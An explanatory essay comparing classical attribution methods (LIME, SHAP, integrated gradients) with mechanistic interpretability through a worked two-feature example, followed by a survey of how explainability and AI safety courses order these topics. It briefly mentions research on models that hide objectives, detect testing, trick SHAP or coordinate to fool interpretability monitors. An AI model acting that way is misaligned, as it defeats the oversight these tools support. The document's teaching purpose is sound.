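# Should AI safety courses teach classical post-hoc explainability first?

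## LIME, SHAP and mechanistic interpretability: what each one computes

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that studies why trained models produce the outputs they do. Its classical tools are post-hoc explanations, which an analyst produces after training without changing the model. Most of them are feature attributions, which give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for its contribution to one prediction. LIME and SHAP, from 2016 and 2017, are the best known. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger line of research, explains a model's behaviour through its activations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output) and the components that produce them.

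University courses on explainability usually begin with attribution. Many courses and fellowships that prepare people for AI safety research skip it and begin with mechanistic interpretability. This leaves open whether a student who wants to do safety research should learn attribution before mechanistic methods, after them, alongside them, or not at all.

Teaching post-hoc explainability "first" could mean a prerequisite course, an opening unit or a short historical lesson. *Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bueff, Papantonis and colleagues, 2022) describes a prerequisite course at the University of Edinburgh, with ten lectures for students and working data scientists, coding exercises on six techniques, and a final project that must use at least two methods from outside the syllabus. An opening unit would be shorter, perhaps a week before the course moves on to the insides of networks.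 The historical lesson would take an hour to cover what attribution methods compute and why many safety researchers turned to other tools, and students could follow it without implementing SHAP. An argument against the prerequisite course may not apply to the historical lesson, and a good case for the lesson does not justify ten lectures.

### A function small enough to check by hand

A single function is enough to compare the methods:

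f(x1, x2) = x1 + x1·x2

The input to explain is (1, 1), where f = 2. The baseline input, which represents both features being absent, is (0, 0), where f = 0. With one feature present, f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1) = 0. So x1 alone adds 1, x2 alone adds nothing, and having both adds a further 1. The attribution methods differ in how they divide that further 1 between x1 and x2.

### Attribution methods

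The simplest method is to remove one feature and measure how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this to an image classifier by covering parts of the picture. *Week 7*, a teaching unit from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, applies the same method to language models. Students record the probability of the output, mask one token (a word or piece of a word), run the model again and take the drop in probability as that token's score. In the example, removing x1 lowers f from 2 to 0, and removing x2 lowers it from 2 to 1, so the scores are 2 and 1. They add up to 3, although f rose by only 2 from the baseline, because removing either feature also removes the joint term, so both scores include its full value.

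Gradient saliency replaces removal with a slope. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score for class c is wᵀI + b for an image I. There the size of each weight in w measures the importance of a pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function, whose weights are the derivative

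w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

where S_c is the network's score for the class. The steps are short. Run the image through the network, backpropagate the class score to the pixels, and take the absolute value at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest of the three channels). The result, laid out as a picture, is a saliency map, and it costs one backward pass.

For the example, ∂f/∂x1 = 1 + x2, which is 2 at (1, 1), and ∂f/∂x2 = x1, which is 1. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Both values are 1 here, so the scores are still (2, 1). They match the removal scores because f is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. The two methods can give different scores when f is not linear in a feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive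 z and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the function's only feature gets a gradient score of zero, even though f is 1 there and 0 at x = 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the points on the line are (α, α). The slope for x1 at each point is 1 + α, which integrates to 1.5, and the slope for x2 is α, which integrates to 0.5. These scores add up to 2, the rise in f. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property they call completeness.

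Software replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral. They advise users to compare the total with the known difference and add steps if the two disagree. With their formula, 20 steps on the example give (1.525, 0.525), a total of 2.05. The user must also pick the baseline, for which Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding (the vector that represents a word) for text. They also argued that the straight line is the one canonical path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely.

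Shapley values arrive at the same pair of numbers by another road. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint cost among the players who incurred it. In model explanation the players are the features. Let N be the set of all features and v(S) the output when only the features in S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

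The factorials only count orderings. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average over every order of arrival. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the name Baseline Shapley for the version in which absent features take their baseline values. Two features have two orders:

- x1 arrives first and lifts f from 0 to 1; x2 then lifts it from 1 to 2. The gains are 1 and 1.
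- x2 arrives first and changes nothing; x1 then lifts f from 0 to 2. The gains are 2 for x1 and 0 for x2.

The average for x1 is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and for x2 it is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

SHAP, named in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. The paper defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, written E[f(z) | z_S], treating absent features as unknown. Most models cannot run with missing features, so a common approximation fills them in with values from the training data, as if the features were independent of each other. The exact formula for M features runs over 2^M subsets, so implementations must sample or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

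The definition of "absent" can matter more than the averaging. In the example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes the Shapley values to (2, 0), because x2 now contributes nothing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses body measurements to show that an all-zero baseline can give odd scores, because zero is an arbitrary reference. With a baseline of averages, a person of average height and weight gets a score of zero for both.

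LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the solution of

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

G is a class of simple models, in practice linear ones, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

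In this sum, z is an altered version of the input, z′ is that version written as a list of on/off switches, D is a distance, and σ sets how fast the weight πₓ falls off with distance.

1. Rewrite the input as switches: each word present or absent, each patch of an image visible or grey.
2. Turn off random subsets of the switches, rebuild the altered inputs and run the model on each.
3. Weight each altered input by its closeness to the original.
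4. Choose at most K features and fit a weighted linear regression on them. The coefficients are the explanation.

This example applies LIME to the two-feature function, using each of the four on/off combinations once, Euclidean distance between the on/off vectors, and a fitted intercept. A version with one feature off has weight a = exp(−1/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. The coefficients are 2 − a/(1 + a) for x1 and 1 − a/(1 + a) for x2. As the kernel widens, a approaches 1 and the coefficients approach (1.5, 0.5). As it narrows, a approaches 0 and they approach (2, 1). At σ = 1 they are roughly (1.73, 0.73). The kernel width, which many users leave at its default, therefore determines how much of the joint term each feature receives.

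Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's regression can produce exact Shapley values if one drops the penalty and replaces the hand-picked kernel with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of switches that are on. They call the result Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite when all switches are on or all are off, which forces the fitted line through both endpoints. In the example this means φ1 + φ2 = 2. The two remaining combinations have equal weight, so the regression minimises (1 − φ1)² + (0 − φ2)² under that constraint, and the answer is again (1.5, 0.5).

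| Method | x1 | x2 | Total | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 2 | 1 | 3 | Drop in output when this feature alone goes to its baseline |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 | Slope at the actual input, scaled by the feature's value |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Average slope between baseline and input, scaled by the change in the feature |
| Baseline Shapley, Kernel SHAP | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Average gain from adding the feature, over all orders |
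| LIME, σ = 1 | 1.73 | 0.73 | 2.46 | Coefficient of a linear fit weighted towards the input |

All of these rows are correct. The relevant value is 2 for measuring what happens if x1 is missing, and 1.5 for dividing the output into shares that add up. The *Saliency Maps* chapter of the online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* makes the same distinction between gradient-only methods, which show how a small change in a pixel would change the prediction, and methods that divide up the difference from a reference image.

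Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree either. They agree here because both split a product of two equal inputs evenly. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, the smaller value and so the one that determines the output, while Shapley values give each feature half. They call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

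### Methods that open the network

All the scores in the table depend only on what f returns. Sundararajan and colleagues make this a requirement, called implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output on every input should get the same attributions. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network computes its output, which this requirement ignores. For example, network A might compute h = x1·x2 and output x1 + h, while network B computes u = 1 + x2 and outputs x1·u. Both compute f, so integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley give them the same attributions, but mechanistic methods can distinguish them by their intermediate steps. Mechanistic methods are literally post-hoc too, since researchers apply them to a trained model, but by convention the term mostly refers to the classical methods. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sorts mechanistic methods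 into techniques that read the internal state and techniques that change it.

In activation patching, the researcher replaces an internal activation with its value from another run and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations of, say, one layer, then runs the Colosseum prompt with that layer overwritten by the saved values. The researcher measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris" and repeats the process for the other layers. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether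 it is sufficient to restore it. If (1, 1) is the clean input and (0, 0) the corrupted one, noising h in network A lowers the output from 2 to 1, and noising u in network B does the same. Denoising distinguishes the two networks. A clean h raises A's output from 0 to 1, but a clean u leaves B's output at 0, because B multiplies it by x1, which is still 0. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show the general pattern. Denoising single components misses the inputs to an AND gate, and noising them misses the inputs to an OR gate, where either one suffices. On large models, researchers often use faster approximations, some of them based on gradients.

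A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations while the model stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted softmax(W·h_k + b) to the activations h_k of successive layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of a probe for the image's class fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. In the toy networks, over the four on/off inputs, a probe on h can detect whether both features are on, while a probe on u can recover x2 but nothing about x1. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. The researcher also has to name the property in advance and supply labelled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned probes from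 diagnostic tools into monitors that flag high-stakes interactions or deceptive intent in a running model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list of properties. Its starting point is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space (these "features" are internal concepts, unlike the input features of LIME and SHAP). Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, look for those directions by training a second network to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

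c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc, with loss ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of c to zero, so that only a few directions are active at a time. The rows of M are the dictionary of directions. Later versions usually train separate weights for encoding and decoding; *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this form, with far more directions than the activation vector has dimensions. People then have to find out what each direction stands for, by reading the texts that activate it most or by changing it and watching the output. One direction that Cunningham and colleagues found responds mainly to apostrophes, and removing it mostly lowers the model's score for a following "s". Other directions are harder to describe. They had a language model write descriptions of the first five directions in one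 layer and then predict activations from them, and the correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. SAEs are meant for layers with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they aren't useful for a function of two numbers.

### What people built them for

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for people who must decide whether to act on a prediction or whether to deploy a model. In their first example, a doctor receives a diagnosis of flu along with the symptoms that counted for and against it. Their most telling example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the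 atheism class. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a random forest as well as on a neural network. In 2016, explaining a prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image network.

Researchers usually applied these methods to tables and images, and often to text. Sundararajan and Najmi motivate attribution with a loan decision and test their analysis on a ten-column table of diabetes patients. Gradient saliency began with photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues tried integrated gradients on a slightly wider range of material (retinal scans, translation and molecules), but each explanation still covers one prediction and the features that went into it. They acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

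Mechanistic interpretability studies that logic. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), as neural networks grew in the 2010s, researchers wanted to know why a model had made a particular decision, and used methods such as LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients to find out. When models began to generalise more widely, some researchers asked instead how a model solves a whole class of problems. The goals listed in the paper include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing their internal mechanisms and predicting what they will do in untested situations. Cunningham and colleagues also begin with the concern that future systems might deceive people. Scores for each word of a prompt provide little evidence about deception. They can identify the words that influenced an answer, but a model that answers honestly and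 one that gives the same answers for strategic reasons would receive the same scores, for the same reason that networks A and B do.

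## What explainability courses and alignment courses put on their syllabuses

The split between explainability courses and alignment courses shows up in a sample of fourteen syllabuses, seven of each kind. All seven explainability courses cover SHAP, and nearly all cover LIME. None of the seven alignment courses visibly teaches either method, although two publish lecture titles so broad that both could come up in class. The sample can show what teachers on each side consider essential and, in a few cases, why, but it was hand-picked from courses with public syllabuses, so it can't show how common either choice is.

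### Explainability courses

The University of Edinburgh course has the fullest public record. Bueff and colleagues published a revised design in *Frontiers in Education* in 2025, with nine lectures instead of ten and the same four tutorials. The first two lectures introduce machine learning and the reasons for explaining it. The third covers SHAP, the first method taught. The remaining lectures cover plots of how predictions change as one feature varies, counterfactuals (the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision), if-then rules for single predictions, tests of how much one training example shaped the model, a way to extract rules from ensembles of decision trees, and future research.

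Bueff and colleagues include SHAP because it is arguably the most popular technique and because Shapley values have proven properties that a class can discuss. They advise teachers to organise a course around types of explanation and stakeholders' questions rather than the order in which researchers developed the techniques. In the 2022 version, they said they introduce the general idea of feature scores before SHAP because they expected another technique to overtake SHAP within a few years, while the goals and difficulties of scoring features would stay much the same.

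None of these reasons concerns preparing students for mechanistic interpretability, which the course leaves out. The lecture on tree ensembles comes closest, because Bueff and colleagues use it to show that a method for one kind of model can make fewer assumptions than one that has to work on any model. The same argument would support looking inside a neural network, but they decided against a neural-network example because the mathematics would have obscured the point. The Edinburgh design therefore supports teaching SHAP early to people who will use it, but not as a first step towards something else.

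Each lecture on a method ends with three open questions, several of them about weaknesses. In one, students explain how a biased model could "trick" SHAP into hiding its bias, and the 2022 version by Bueff and colleagues refers teachers to research on models that do this. In another, students propose a remedy for Kernel SHAP's assumption that features are independent. Under that assumption, the method could combine an age of 19 with 30 years in the same job in a table of loan applicants, and include the model's output for this impossible person in its average.

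In the SHAP workbook, students predict who will fail a school subject. They are asked to explain what a SHAP value of −1.5 means and whether it can be expressed as a probability. For the tree-based model in the exercise, the software's default scores are in log-odds, so −1.5 multiplies the odds by about 0.22. That lowers a predicted probability of 50% to 18%, but lowers one of 90% only to 67%. A given score therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in percentage points, which is easy to miss on a bar chart.

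"Attribution first" describes the other syllabuses only loosely. Duke University's online course *Explainable Machine Learning* opens with LIME and SHAP. Paderborn University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches them in the fourth of five topics, after evaluation strategies, simple models such as decision trees, and methods that describe a model as a whole. Umeå University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also teaches interpretable models before LIME and SHAP. At Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, students cover definitions, the EU AI Act, fairness and inherently interpretable models before saliency maps, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, which come in the third of six topics. After covering models that people can read directly, these three courses introduce attribution as a way to explain models that are too complicated to read.

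The courses also differ in how much they teach about the ways explanation methods fail. Universitat Pompeu Fabra warns in its course description that it is often difficult to get faithful and stable explanations from LIME and SHAP, and its fourth topic covers stability, evaluation metrics and adversarial attacks on explanations. Duke University has students critically evaluate attention and saliency methods for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Umeå University has its students assess whether explanations are valid and reliable.

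USI's *Machine Learning Explainability*, an elective for first-year doctoral students in Lugano, goes furthest in questioning the popular methods. Its teachers call their perspective adversarial and warn that LIME and SHAP can mislead when they come from generic tools and people read them out of context. Students break explainers into functional blocks, study the settings of each block, and build new explainers for the problem at hand, rather than surveying the popular methods. For LIME, the blocks would include the on/off switches for parts of the input, the sampling and the kernel width. Of the explainability courses in the sample, this one probably offers a future safety researcher the most, because the habit of asking which setting produced a result also applies to methods that examine a network's internals.

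*Explanations* (2021), from the second week of Stanford's trustworthy machine learning course CS329T, has students implement LIME from scratch for homework and saliency maps and integrated gradients in a lab. The discussion questions include what a sensible baseline would be for images, audio, text and tables, and what is special about Shapley values.

The same class also covers applying attribution to the inside of a network. The technique, influence-directed explanations, splits a network f(x) = g(h(x)) at a layer z = h(x) and averages the gradient of g with respect to each neuron in z over a chosen set of inputs. One slide gives the example of explaining why an image classifier chose "sports car" over "convertible".

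This treatment distinguishes networks A and B from the previous section, which had identical integrated gradients scores. At the input (1, 1), network A's output x1 + h has a slope of 1 in both x1 and h, while network B's output x1·u has a slope of 2 in x1 and 1 in u. So Stanford was already teaching a way to move from attribution to internal components in a single class in 2021.

### Alignment courses

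BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic startup that trains people for AI safety work, runs a free online course called *Technical AI Safety*. The course takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. It covers mechanistic interpretability, alignment training, evaluations, AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model could do) and scalable oversight (supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors).

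BlueDot Impact's interpretability unit, *Unit 4*, includes an hour of reading called "Interpretability in practice". The readings cover what probes can and can't reveal, monitoring a model's written reasoning, models that researchers have deliberately misaligned for study, probes for hallucination, and an audit of a language model for a hidden objective. They don't include LIME or SHAP. The closest reading to those methods is "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution", an optional paper in an older unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*. The paper uses a direction in the model's activations to measure how sensitive a prediction is to a human concept, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. Students who had never studied feature attribution could follow the method, but the title would mean little to them.

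In *Week 6* of its fellowship, the student-run group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) covers interpretability and evaluations. By the end of the week, fellows should be able to describe what probes and attribution graphs reveal, name one concrete finding about a frontier model, and give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. The 23 recommended and further readings include work by both critics and enthusiasts, and none is about LIME or SHAP.

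Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) was a five-day course. The first day covered the alignment problem and the second covered training and evaluation methods, with no teaching of older interpretability methods on either day. The third day introduced mechanistic interpretability, alongside scheming and monitoring, and included an afternoon lab on activation patching in a large language model.

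UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) spends a whole term on interpretability, but it leaves out attribution too. The statistician Will Fithian, the philosopher Wes Holliday and the doctoral student Sean Richardson organised it as a graduate reading group with 15 weekly meetings. The readings run from circuits and activation patching to sparse autoencoders and end with a paper on language models that coordinate to fool automated interpretability. One of the opening questions is how mechanistic explanations differ from post-hoc rationalisations, yet no reading is devoted to the classical post-hoc methods. The review article in the first week may describe them in passing. An hour on what LIME and SHAP compute would fit well, since it would give students something definite to compare mechanistic explanations with.

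The Harvard and Stanford courses are harder to classify. One of the 13 sessions in Harvard's graduate course *AI Safety* (CS 2881R, 2025) was on interpretability. Its topics were activations, sparse autoencoders, black-box models and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering). "Black-box models" could mean attribution or something quite different.

The Stanford (2024) schedule for the safety course CS120 has a lecture on "inner interpretability methods" in week 5 and one on explaining black boxes in week 7. If the second lecture covered LIME or SHAP, which would fit naturally there, CS120 taught mechanistic methods before attribution that year. The Stanford (2025) schedule has only one lecture on interpretability.

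ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a bootcamp in London with free online materials. ARENA (2026) scheduled its ninth round for October and November 2026, with an optional week on neural networks followed by a week on transformers and interpretability. Participants build a version of the language model GPT-2, trace how attention heads (components that move information between words) perform a simple grammatical task, and work with probes and with steering vectors, which shift a model's activations in a chosen direction. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists the 12 interpretability exercise sets in the online materials, and none has LIME or SHAP in its title.

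In the announcement of its newest exercises, ARENA recommends building a transformer from scratch before any of them, says that the introduction to mechanistic interpretability helps with some, and lists no other prerequisites. Kaieda, who also described learning this material, mostly got stuck on the shapes of tensors (the multi-dimensional arrays in which a network stores its numbers) and seldom on the mathematics. This is one learner's account, but if it is typical, a week of SHAP on spreadsheets would not give learners the practice they need.

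Bootcamp participants may already know attribution. ARENA (2026) reports that 12 of the 26 participants in the previous round held or were working towards doctorates, many of them in other sciences, where some may well have used SHAP. ARENA's syllabus shows that its designers see no need to teach attribution, but it doesn't quite show that beginners do without it.

Alignment courses do teach some methods closely related to attribution, under other names. In one ARENA exercise, students build attribution graphs, which use gradients to measure how strongly one internal feature of a network affects another. In another, they apply feature removal to a model's written reasoning by resampling one chunk and seeing how the rest of the answer changes. Students who know saliency and removal scores would recognise both ideas, but the exercises teach them from scratch.

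Alignment courses also teach failures, mostly those of their own methods. UC Berkeley's course aims to teach students to recognise weak or misleading interpretability evidence, and spends a week on causal scrubbing, a procedure for testing mechanistic hypotheses. ARENA asks students to find out why a steering experiment failed. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability*, a seminar that covers circuits and sparse autoencoders, has a class titled "Complications", with papers on an interpretability illusion in the language model BERT and another in activation patching. Teachers can therefore show students why to distrust a neat explanation without using LIME or SHAP, though the classical methods might make this easier.

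In the table, a dash means that the course description gives no information. Class time leaves out homework.

| Course | Year | Intended students | Class time | LIME and SHAP | Mechanistic methods | Failures of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueff and colleagues, Edinburgh | 2025 (published) | Data scientists in industry, MSc students | 9 lectures, 4 tutorials | SHAP in lecture 3; LIME as an optional substitute | None | Discussion questions; final lecture |
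| Duke University | — | Data scientists, machine learning engineers | — | First | None named | Attention and saliency |
| Paderborn University | 2025 | Master's students | About 22 hours of lectures, plus tutorials | Topic 4 of 5 | Feature visualisation only | Evaluation strategies |
| Universitat Pompeu Fabra | — | Students with basic machine learning | — | Topic 3 of 6 | Attention only | Faithfulness, stability, attacks |
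| Umeå University | 2025 | Master's level | 7.5 credits (an eighth of a year) | Topic 3 of 7 | None named | Validity, reliability, metrics |
| USI | — | First-year doctoral students | — | Main examples | None named | Central theme |
| Stanford, CS329T | 2021 | — | — | Week 2; students code LIME | Attribution to neurons | Baselines, implementation choices |
| BlueDot Impact | — | Researchers, engineers, people early in their careers | 30 hours, including reading | Not in the "Interpretability in practice" readings | Unit 4 of 6 | — |
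| MAIA, MIT | 2026 | Fellows of a student-run group | — | Not in the recommended or further readings | Week 6 | Case against relying on interpretability |
| Oxford | 2025 | All Oxford students; labs for one doctoral programme | 12 hours of lectures, 12 of labs, a guest day | None listed | Day 3, with a patching lab | — |
| UC Berkeley | 2026 | Graduate students from several fields | About 22 hours | None in the schedule | Most weeks | Misleading evidence, deceptive explanations |
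| Harvard, CS 2881R | 2025 | Graduate students | About 36 hours | Unclear | 1 session of 13 | — |
| Stanford, CS120 | 2024 | — | — | Possibly week 7 | Week 5 | — |
| Stanford, CS120 | 2025 | — | — | Unclear | Possibly week 6 | — |
| ARENA | 2026 | Programmers and researchers moving into AI safety | 4–5 weeks, full time | None listed | Week 1 | Failed steering experiment |

### Different students, different models

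Much of the difference follows from who the students are and which models they'll work on. Paderborn University introduces its course with a rejected loan applicant, a developer with a misbehaving system, and a manager who must comply with strict regulations. Duke University mentions healthcare, finance and criminal justice. In the Edinburgh project, students choose a model and argue to an imagined stakeholder that it should be kept or dropped. Bueff and colleagues suggest persuading a bank to reject a credit-scoring model, and have also taught the material to data scientists in banking.

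These students need to explain individual decisions in a way that an applicant, a manager or a regulator can follow. Many will work with tabular data and ensembles of decision trees, like the one in the SHAP workbook. A tree ensemble has no layers of activations to patch or probe, so the standard mechanistic tools don't apply to it. A credit analyst may never use activation patching, so it hardly matters to them whether a course teaches SHAP first.

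BlueDot Impact points its graduates towards research fellowships, technical policy and safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. ARENA's alumni include safety engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the models in the two courses' exercises are language models, and the researcher usually has access to the weights. The exercises involve finding out whether a model is hiding an objective or can tell that it is being tested, and a list of the words that most influenced the model's output does not settle either question.

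Students heading into technical policy are a partial exception. Someone who advises a regulator on the EU AI Act may well have to judge a SHAP chart in a company's paperwork, and none of the alignment syllabuses appears to prepare them for that. A unit on attribution would be directly useful in that job, whether or not it helps them understand mechanistic methods.

The intended audience doesn't fully explain the difference between the syllabuses, however. USI teaches doctoral students, who will presumably do research, and half of the 16 Edinburgh students who answered a survey were postgraduate researchers. Bueff and colleagues say that a variant for master's students might put more weight on derivations, to train future researchers in explainability. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) describes a University of Amsterdam graduate course on fairness, accountability,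 confidentiality and transparency that has a technical, research-minded audience and centres on reproducing published work. Explainability courses therefore train researchers too, but for their own field. Habit and the interests of the available teachers probably account for some of the remaining difference. Some courses combine the two traditions, including Cambridge's L193, Stanford's CS221M and Northeastern's Neural Mechanics.

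Time also limits what an alignment course could add. BlueDot's students spend about five hours on each unit, including reading and discussion. Harvard's interpretability session lasted two hours and 45 minutes. The Edinburgh project alone requires at least 14 hours. A prerequisite on the Edinburgh scale would take several times as long as these courses spend on interpretability. An hour on what LIME and SHAP compute would take a fifth of a BlueDot unit. Berkeley, which spends a whole term on the subject, could fit that hour in much more easily.

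### What the courses know about their results

A syllabus is an imperfect guide to what students learn. LIME has no lecture of its own at Edinburgh, but students used it in their final projects. Bueff and colleagues found that about 89% of students used at least three techniques, although two were enough, and that 87% of those students compared SHAP scores with LIME scores. Similarly, a teacher at Oxford or Harvard could spend ten minutes on saliency maps before turning to activation patching, even if the syllabus doesn't mention them.

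The Edinburgh course is also the only one of the seven explainability courses with published results. All the students passed, and the 16 survey respondents' scores on a course-quality questionnaire totaled 12,050. That total is hard to interpret on its own, but if it sums 16 students' answers to 12 items, each on a scale from −100 to 100, the average answer was equivalent to about 4.3 out of 5.

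Students found SHAP easy to run, but most found it hardest to analyse and evaluate the output of the techniques. 15% received a borderline pass because their arguments made too little use of what the explanations had shown. Safety students who took the course to learn critical judgement would be relying on the part it taught least successfully.

Among alignment courses, ARENA surveyed the 26 participants in its eighth round before and after the programme. Their average self-rated competence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.3 out of 10, and their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. In the course evaluation by Harvard (2025), 44 of 65 students responded, and the 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with a departmental average of 3.99.

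These ratings come from people who chose the course, and ARENA made offers to only 30 of its 571 applicants. The ratings suggest that students can enjoy an alignment course and gain confidence from it without a unit on LIME or SHAP. No course in either group taught students the methods in different orders and then gave them the same research task. CS120 came closest to a natural experiment when it replaced its two separate lectures with one, but the schedules don't show how the change affected students.

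## Three courses that teach both, in three different orders

Cambridge, Stanford and Northeastern each run a course that teaches both attribution and mechanistic interpretability, and each puts the two in a different order. The courses show what students already know when they reach each method, and how a teacher can use that knowledge. None of the three has published a comparison of orders, so we can't tell from these courses which order produces better researchers.

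### Cambridge: attribution first, safety last

L193 is a 16-hour module at the University of Cambridge for up to 20 master's-level students. Its 2024–25 syllabus has eight topics. The first is an overview, and the next two cover attribution methods that perturb the input, such as LIME and SHAP, and attribution methods that send scores back through the network, such as saliency maps. Later topics include explanations in terms of human concepts, networks designed to be interpretable, influential training examples, and counterfactuals, but the syllabus does not mention mechanistic interpretability.

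Students learned some mechanistic interpretability anyway. Cambridge's fifth lecture that year was called "Influence Functions and Mechanistic Interpretability", and its slides show how to search for a circuit, a set of components that together produce one behaviour. The example prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The researcher draws the network as a graph and replaces the activation on one connection with its value from a prompt where the war starts in 1701. If the output hardly changes, the researcher deletes the connection and moves on to the next. The lecture also covers an automated version of this search and sparse autoencoders. Even a detailed syllabus can therefore omit something the course teaches, so the alignment courses whose syllabuses don't mention LIME or SHAP may still teach them.

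The University of Cambridge's *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* is the version of L193 that will run in early 2027. It describes explainability and interpretability as "central technical pillars of AI safety", and it differs from the older syllabus in several ways:

| | 2024–25 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Practicals | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Student presentations of papers | 6 hours | None |
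| Feature attribution | 2 of 8 topics | 1 of 9 topics |
| Mechanistic interpretability, language models, AI safety | Not in the syllabus | Last 3 of 9 topics |
| Counterfactual explanations | Last topic | Not in the syllabus |
| Mechanistic skills in the objectives | Probing a network for concepts | Activation patching, ablations, steering |

Much of this change had already happened a year earlier. Cambridge's 2025–26 syllabus lists mechanistic interpretability and a third practical, although its objectives still describe the older methods. Of the ten lectures that year, one is on feature importance and two are on mechanistic interpretability. The year before, attribution had one of the six lectures and parts of two others. The mini-project, which counts for 70% of the mark, has changed more slowly. Students choose a paper to re-implement and extend, and the number of mechanistic papers on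 offer rose from 2 of 20 to 5 of 24.

The new objectives list practical skills from both traditions. Students should be able to use LIME, SHAP and Anchors (which explains a prediction with an if-then rule), and to implement and evaluate four gradient-based methods, including saliency maps and integrated gradients. They should also know how to apply activation patching, ablation (removing a component to see the effect) and steering, and be able to judge what interpretability tools contribute to AI safety.

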